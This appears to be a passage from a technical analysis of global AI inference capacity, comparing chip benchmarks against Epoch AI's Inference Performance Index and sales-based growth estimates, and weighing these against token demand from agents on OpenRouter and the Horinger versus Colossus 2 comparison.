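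Academic measurements from 2026 covered a wider range of designs, with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova as well as Intel's Gaudi. The best platform varied with batch size, text length and model size. The Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi systems also drew 10 to 60% more power when idle than the Nvidia and AMD chips, so their promised efficiency depends on keeping them busy. The TEAS benchmark also covers Cerebras, along with the chip company Tenstorrent. According to EPCC, it is funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, rather than by chip makers.

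### Are the results closer to FLOP/s or to the index?

The table collects the pairs for which there are usable ratios.

| Pair | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 ÷ H100 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| B300 ÷ B200 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.97 to 1.65 |
| B300 ÷ MI355X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| B300 ÷ H100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 12, per dollar |
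| GB300 rack ÷ Hopper | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.6 | 1.7 to 2.4 | up to 20, per megawatt |

*Measured ratios are throughput per chip unless marked. The last row counts agents served.*

The B300's factor of 12 over the H100 comes from AgentX on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, which the B300 ran at 4 bits. A B300 costs more than an H100, so its lead per chip must be larger than its lead per dollar. Likewise, a GB300 draws more power than a Hopper chip, so 20 times as many agents per megawatt means more than 20 times as many per chip. Epoch's scores rate a GB300 as equivalent to 25 H100s and imply that a B300 is equivalent to about 13. Both measured figures are much closer to those scores than to 2.5.

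These results are encouraging for the index but don't confirm it. SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis used their own models and speed targets, and the figure of 20 is a best case. A defender of FLOP/s could also object that the table uses the wrong peak. At 4-bit precision, a GB300 is rated 7.6 times as fast as an H100, which would explain much of the factor of 12 without considering memory. Differences in software could explain some of the rest.

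Comparing the H100 and H200 helps with that objection, because the two chips have the same arithmetic units and support the same number formats. Based on FLOP/s, they should perform equally at any number of bits, yet the H200 outperformed the H100 by 9 to 41%. This is solid evidence that memory matters, but on its own it would justify a correction of tens of percent, not a factor of ten. Larger factors require a model that nearly fills the older chip's memory, and the best evidence for that effect is the cache measurement on the B200 and B300.

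Neither approach can explain the gap between the B300 and the MI355X. Their main specifications match, yet the B300 produced about three times as much output on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Measuring against modeling

The main argument for measuring is that serious limits often don't appear on specification sheets. On MiniMax M3, AMD's servers got no benefit from storing caches in ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* traces this to AMD's software, which lacked a function for copying many small pieces of data in a single operation. In another case, TensorRT-LLM took an average of 185 milliseconds per call to convert an agent's whole history into tokens, which fell to 11 milliseconds after a change that converted only the new text. A calculation based on memory and arithmetic would have missed both problems.

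The main argument for modeling chip performance is coverage. InferenceX tests 15 kinds of hardware, counting Trainium3, while Epoch's database has specifications for more than 180 chips. The tests use over 1,000 chips and about 2 megawatts of power, so extending them to every old or obscure chip would be expensive. The tests also use models that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own models with their own software, which may get more performance from the same chips. SemiAnalysis uses Kimi K3 as a stand-in for the size of Anthropic's largest models, but architectural details could still make a big difference.

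It is debatable which software should be used to measure a chip's performance. AMD's chips often perform best with ATOM, but most AI laboratories don't want to use it because it lacks features they need. A buyer would want to know how the MI355X performs with vLLM, which customers actually use, while someone estimating what the hardware could do in an emergency might prefer the ATOM figure.

Google Cloud recommends using both methods, with small tests of individual functions and roofline analysis to estimate what a chip should achieve, and full model runs to measure its real performance. Epoch could do something similar for a few well-tested chips, for example by replacing rated bandwidth with the bandwidth that software reaches. Correcting each maker's scores using its benchmark results would be riskier. If Epoch divided the MI355X's score by three because of AMD's software in July, its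 estimate of the world's capacity would jump when AMD fixed the software, even though nobody had installed new chips.

InferenceX has no results for many of the chips in Epoch's sales data, including all those from Huawei and Cambricon. Any estimate of what these chips add to the world's inference capacity has to start from their specifications.

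## Sales records: how fast the world's inference capacity is growing

Epoch's sales records give the number of chips of each type, and the Inference Performance Index gives each type a weight. Li combined the two and estimated on 18 November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The year probably ended with the third quarter of 2026, since Epoch had published estimates of Google's chip shipments for that quarter two weeks before Li's estimate.

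Both totals start from the same list of chips:

$$
\text{compute} = n_1 c_1 + n_2 c_2 + \dots \qquad \text{inference capacity} = n_1 s_1 + n_2 s_2 + \dots
$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of chips of the first type, $c_1$ is that type's 8-bit speed and $s_1$ is its score on the index. The difference between 2.6 and 4.6 therefore comes entirely from the weights. Since 4.6 ÷ 2.6 is about 1.8, the average unit of compute could do 1.8 times as much agentic inference at the end of the year as at the start. A total that grows by a constant factor $g$ per year doubles every $12 \ln 2 / \ln g$ months, so inference capacity doubles every 5.5 months and compute every 8.7.

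The chips sold during the year must have differed even more from the older ones. If both figures cover the whole stock and owners retired no chips, the new chips added 1.6 times the original compute and 3.6 times the original inference capacity. They would then have had 2.25 times as much inference capacity per unit of compute as the older chips had on average.

### How Epoch counts the chips

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so You and colleagues estimate them differently for each company. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue by estimated prices. For example, AMD earned roughly $1.5 billion from AI chips in the third quarter of 2024, and its main model cost $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it would have sold 100,000 to 150,000 chips. For Google, they start from Broadcom's AI revenue, take the 65 to 70% that Broadcom attributes to custom chips, estimate Google's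 share of that, and divide by a price based on production costs and Broadcom's margin.

You et al. estimate Amazon's chip numbers mostly from its data centers. They assume that the two campuses built for Anthropic hold about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, possibly counting only those made entirely in China, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. You et al. favor the SemiAnalysis estimate because it is more detailed.

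The ranges in Epoch AI's sales table show how much the quality of the evidence varies. For the last quarter of 2024, the 90% range for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is 580,000 to 797,000 chips, while the range for Google's TPU v5e is 184,000 to 443,000. In a note beside the Huawei entries, Epoch AI cautions against taking their ranges too literally.

Errors of this kind affect a growth rate less than a total. If Epoch overestimated every quarter's sales by 20%, both growth figures would stay the same. A mistake about the mix of chips in the latest year would matter more, especially a mistake about how many Blackwell chips went into 72-chip racks, which Epoch can't work out from revenue figures alone.

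### The shift to Blackwell

Dividing each index score by the chip's 8-bit speed shows which sales could have raised capacity faster than compute:

| Chip | 8-bit speed, H100 = 1 | Inference performance, H100 = 1 | Performance per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 2.5 | about 13 | about 5 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 2.5 | about 25 | about 10 |

The main cause was very probably Nvidia's Blackwell generation, especially the racks. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, so its product mix affects the total most. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the B300 already produced most of Nvidia's AI revenue in January 2026, and the H100 less than a tenth. Google's TPUs also added a lot of compute, but they raised the ratio of capacity to compute only if they score well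 for their 8-bit speed.

Suppose the world's stock had only two kinds of chips, with GB300s making up 30% of compute at the start of the year and H100s the rest. To match the estimated growth of 2.6-fold in compute and 4.6-fold in inference capacity, GB300s would have to supply about 81% of the added compute, raising their share of the total from 30% to 62%. That is plausible, since Epoch AI put the GB200 and GB300 at roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

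The same example shows how much the answer depends on the index. Keep the chip sales fixed and change only the GB300's advantage per unit of compute:

| GB300's performance per unit of compute, H100 = 1 | Growth in inference capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6× |
| 2 | 3.2× |
| 5 | 4.1× |
| 10 | 4.6× |
| 20 | 4.9× |

*An illustration with two kinds of chips, not Epoch's data.*

Halving the GB300's score lowers the growth factor only from 4.6 to 4.1, because the GB300s already in the stock at the start of the year also count for half as much. The growth estimate is therefore much less sensitive to that score than the comparison between the two chips is. Someone who thinks the factor of 25 is far too high can still accept that capacity grew about fourfold.

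Switching to a new chip generation also has a limited effect. If GB300s rose from 62% of compute to all of it, inference capacity per unit of compute would increase only another 1.5-fold. After that, inference capacity and total compute would grow at the same rate until a better chip arrived. Vera Rubin may be that chip, but projecting 4.6-fold growth into the future means assuming that each new generation improves on the last by about as much as Blackwell did.

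### Stocks, sales and different years

Epoch has published several growth rates for AI compute, and they are easy to confuse. Some describe the stock (all chips sold so far), and others describe the flow (chips sold in one quarter or year).

| Quantity | Stock or flow | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Stock | since 2022 | about 3.3× a year |
| Total compute | Stock | 2025 | 3× |
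| Total 8-bit compute | Stock | year to late 2026 | 2.6× |
| New compute | Flow | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7× |
| New compute per quarter | Flow | since 2024 | about 2.5× a year |
| Agentic inference capacity | Stock | year to late 2026 | 4.6× |

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the quarterly figure and describes it as a slowdown from a surge in 2023. The sales table shows that surge in Nvidia and Google's combined chip sales, which rose nearly sixfold, from about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 693,000 a year later.

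The growth figures agree well when each is applied to the period it covers. If the stock at the end of 2024 is set at 100 units, Epoch AI's estimate that it tripled in 2025 implies sales of 200 units that year. Sales had grown 2.7-fold from 2024, so 2024 sales were 74 units and the stock at the end of 2023 was 26. The stock therefore grew 3.8-fold in 2024. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will reach 500 units and bring the stock to 800, which is 2.7 times the 2025 level and close to Li's figure of 2.6.

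When sales grow at a steady rate, growth in the stock gradually falls toward that rate. The decline from 3.8 to 3 to 2.6 is therefore a delayed effect of the 2023 surge and doesn't require a new slowdown in sales. Because growth has declined, 4.6 should be compared with the latest year's 2.6, not with the 3.3 for the whole period since 2022. Using 3.3 would include the fast early period and put the gain per unit of compute at 1.4 instead of 1.8.

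### Memory bandwidth as a check

Epoch AI also measured the stock of chips without the index, by multiplying the number of each chip shipped by its rated memory bandwidth and adding up the results. The total was 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. This calculation requires no assumptions about models, output speeds or links. The ranges are narrow because they cover only uncertainty about which variants of certain chips sold best.

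Nvidia's combined reporting of the H100 and H200 caused the most trouble. From trade reports and company statements, Epoch estimated that the H200's share of the two rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth and 85% early in 2025. As a check, it compared the resulting totals with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips by October 2025. (Epoch takes that figure to exclude China.)

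Bandwidth grew faster than compute probably because of H200 and H20 sales, so the difference may not support Li's result. Replacing H100s with GB300s hardly changes the ratio of bandwidth to 8-bit speed, while adding H200s or H20s raises it. According to Epoch's table, Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024. They count as only 144,000 H100e but have as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s.

The bandwidth estimate therefore confirms that memory and arithmetic can grow at different rates across the world's chips. But it is weak evidence for the figure of 4.6, which depends more on memory capacity, the links within racks and probably 4-bit arithmetic.

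### From chips to tokens

In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI also asked whether the world's chips could meet the demand for tokens. Its estimate of supply covered 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 racks of GB300s, all serving Kimi K2.6. Each request had 1,000 tokens of output and 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input. Requests with 8,000 input tokens represented ordinary use, and the longer ones represented use by agents.

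For a GB200 rack serving $b$ of the shortest requests at once, Epoch first added up the arithmetic and the memory reads. Good software can prefill one batch while it decodes another, so the longer of the two sets the time for a batch:

$$
t \approx \max(1.5\,b,\ 869 + 0.5\,b) \text{ milliseconds}
$$

Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, and the term $0.5\,b$ is the time spent reading the caches. Arithmetic becomes the limit at 869 requests. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches this point at 130 requests, because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the input length.

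Epoch then accounted for speculative decoding, which can triple decode speed at a fixed batch size but doesn't speed up prefill. The overall gain was 1.6- to 2-fold.

The calculation so far assumed perfect hardware. When Epoch compared it with 111 InferenceX runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, the calculation overestimated performance fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. It fit the runs best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth (a figure that includes time lost to communication), with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to about 400,000.

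Across all the racks, this gave 20 billion output tokens per second for the shortest requests, 6 billion for the middle type and 500 million for the longest. The last figure equals about 150,000 tokens a month for every person on Earth.

#### Demand in the May essay

Epoch had only rough indicators of demand. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output. At eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million of those would be output. The research publication Exponential View estimated 5 billion tokens per second across all providers. The chips could have handled that much with short or medium requests, even if every request had used a trillion-weight model.

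Demand from software developers would be harder to meet. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day on Epoch's assumptions. Some Apple engineers could spend up to 300 dollars a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If everyone in the world who programs with AI daily worked at those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could supply 500 million per second at the longest input length.

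Epoch expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while both Google's traffic and the world total were growing about tenfold. It concluded that a shortage was near, especially for agents with long inputs, and that large models would become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Epoch acknowledged that this comparison is weak, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those token counts are, and because better software makes tokens cheaper and creates new uses for them.

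#### What the new estimate changes

With Li's figure, supply for agentic work grows 4.6x a year instead of 3.4x, at least for one year. Demand growing tenfold a year would still gain on supply, but more slowly. If supply starts at 500 million tokens per second and demand at the low figure of 200 million, demand catches up after 14 months instead of 10. At the high figure of 4 billion, supply was already far short of demand in May.

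The index's agentic workload probably affects the level of supply more than its growth. Epoch's essay left out cache reuse. With 95% of the input already cached, memory reads become the limit for a 128,000-token request. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, each chip can read about 69 GB in the 29 milliseconds available per token. After reading its share of the weights, each chip has enough bandwidth left to serve 14 sessions, or 480 tokens per second. The 3.4 million chips could then produce about 1.6 billion tokens per second even without speculative decoding, three times Epoch's figure.

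If capacity starts at 1.6 billion and demand at 200 million, demand would catch up in 23 months at the old growth rate for capacity and 32 months at the new one. The essay's warning about long requests was therefore probably too urgent, but it still holds as long as demand grows much faster than fivefold a year. That assumption rests on token counts that deserve a closer look.

### Agents' share of the tokens

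The company OpenRouter gives customers access to many providers' models through one interface. According to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026), it processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026, 25 times as many as in the previous twelve months. In the last full week of November, it processed 250 trillion, or about 410 million per second.

OpenRouter classifies its customers' access keys by how they are used, based on seven signals such as how often requests call tools and how quickly requests follow one another. In November 2026, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens, up from 19% in December 2025. In October, they averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for keys whose use resembled a person typing. The label describes a pattern of use, so a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" key.

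The agents' share depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure, November 2026 | Agentic keys' share |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 79% |
| Spending | 54% |
| Requests | 21% |

The shares differ because the average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, while the average human request contained about 3,500. Input made up 99% of agentic tokens, and much of it was earlier material that a provider could read from its cache. Users paid nearly eight times as much for an uncached input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token.

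This weakens the case for tenfold growth in demand. When people switch from chatting to running agents, token use rises much faster than the work the chips have to do. OpenRouter's customers spent about 9 times as much as in the year before while using 25 times as many tokens, and since early October 2026, weekly spending on the platform has not kept pace with token use. Spending is also an imperfect measure of chip time, since customers moved to cheaper models and providers changed their prices. But the gap suggests that tokens alone exaggerate how fast demand for hardware is growing.

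For the index, the 54% is probably the most useful of the three shares, because prices roughly follow the cost of serving a request. By that measure, agentic work was about half of the activity on OpenRouter in November 2026, up from a fifth a year earlier. Agents were important enough to justify their own index, but a large part of inference was still other work, for which the world's capacity probably grew less than 4.6-fold. OpenRouter is also only one part of the market, and its customers may be more price-conscious than those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, since models with downloadable weights handled 78% of its tokens in late November.

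### Horinger, Colossus 2 and the H20

The choice of measure can change comparisons between countries more than it changes estimates of world growth. For example, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Another measure could give a different figure, because Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which have a different balance of arithmetic and memory from Nvidia's.

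Suppose for illustration that Horinger contains only Ascend 910Cs and Colossus 2 only GB300s. A 910C has about 31% of a GB300's 8-bit speed. The earlier formula for agent sessions, with a trillion-weight model and 35 tokens per second per user, gives a different ratio, and the result depends on how Huawei links its chips:

| Measure | 910C ÷ GB300, per chip | Horinger ÷ Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
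| 8-bit compute | 0.31 | 7% |
| Agent sessions, 910Cs in groups of 384 | 0.43 | 10% |
| Agent sessions, 910Cs in groups of 8 | 0.15 | 3% |

*The last two rows are illustrations from memory capacity and bandwidth alone, not Epoch's estimates.*

In a large group, the 910C benefits from its high bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, but in a group of eight, each chip spends most of its reading time on the weights. The 10% figure is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out prefill and communication. A 910C running at half its rated arithmetic speed would spend 11 of every 13 seconds prefilling new input to support 19 sessions, which leaves little time for attention and decode. Still, the two illustrations differ threefold, so Horinger's share of inference capacity is uncertain even if Cottier's estimate of its compute is exactly right.

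Measured in H100e, the H20s that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market in 2024 count for less than Huawei's entire output that year. If an H20 serves as many agents as an H100, a fairly cautious assumption given its larger memory, they are worth 963,000 H100s for inference. Even then, compared with the newest American hardware, they would count for less by the index than by 8-bit speed, matching about 39,000 GB300s instead of about 58,000.

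China has roughly 10% of the world's AI compute, but its share of the world's inference capacity could be larger or smaller. The more 72-chip racks other countries own, the smaller that share is likely to be, and US export rules probably keep most of these racks outside China.

### Chips sold and chips in use

Sales records show when a chip changed hands, which can be months before it starts running. You et al., for instance, counted a million Trainium2 chips for Amazon's campus in Indiana in January 2026. Nobody had confirmed that all of them were running, but You et al. reasoned that Amazon must at least have bought them. A running total of sales also includes old chips that have failed or gone into storage.

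A constant delay between a chip's sale and its first use lowers the capacity running at any moment but doesn't change the growth rate. If every chip starts work three months after its sale, running compute is 79% of the total sold when compute grows 2.6-fold a year. For inference capacity, which grows 4.6-fold, the share is 68%, because recently sold chips make up more of the total. Longer delays for complicated new racks would reduce the share further.

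Many of the chips in operation are used for training or research experiments instead of inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference, which can't be determined from sales records. This division affects how fast the capacity serving users grows. If the share of capacity that owners devote to inference rose from 40% to 50% in a year, the capacity serving users would grow 5.8-fold instead of 4.6-fold. If the share fell from 40% to 30%, that capacity would grow 3.5-fold.

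Even chips reserved for inference don't run full batches around the clock. Epoch AI noted in May that Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak times and offered incentives to use its models at other hours. A provider in that position can turn customers away in the afternoon and have idle chips at night, so it may serve far fewer tokens in a day than its hardware could produce.
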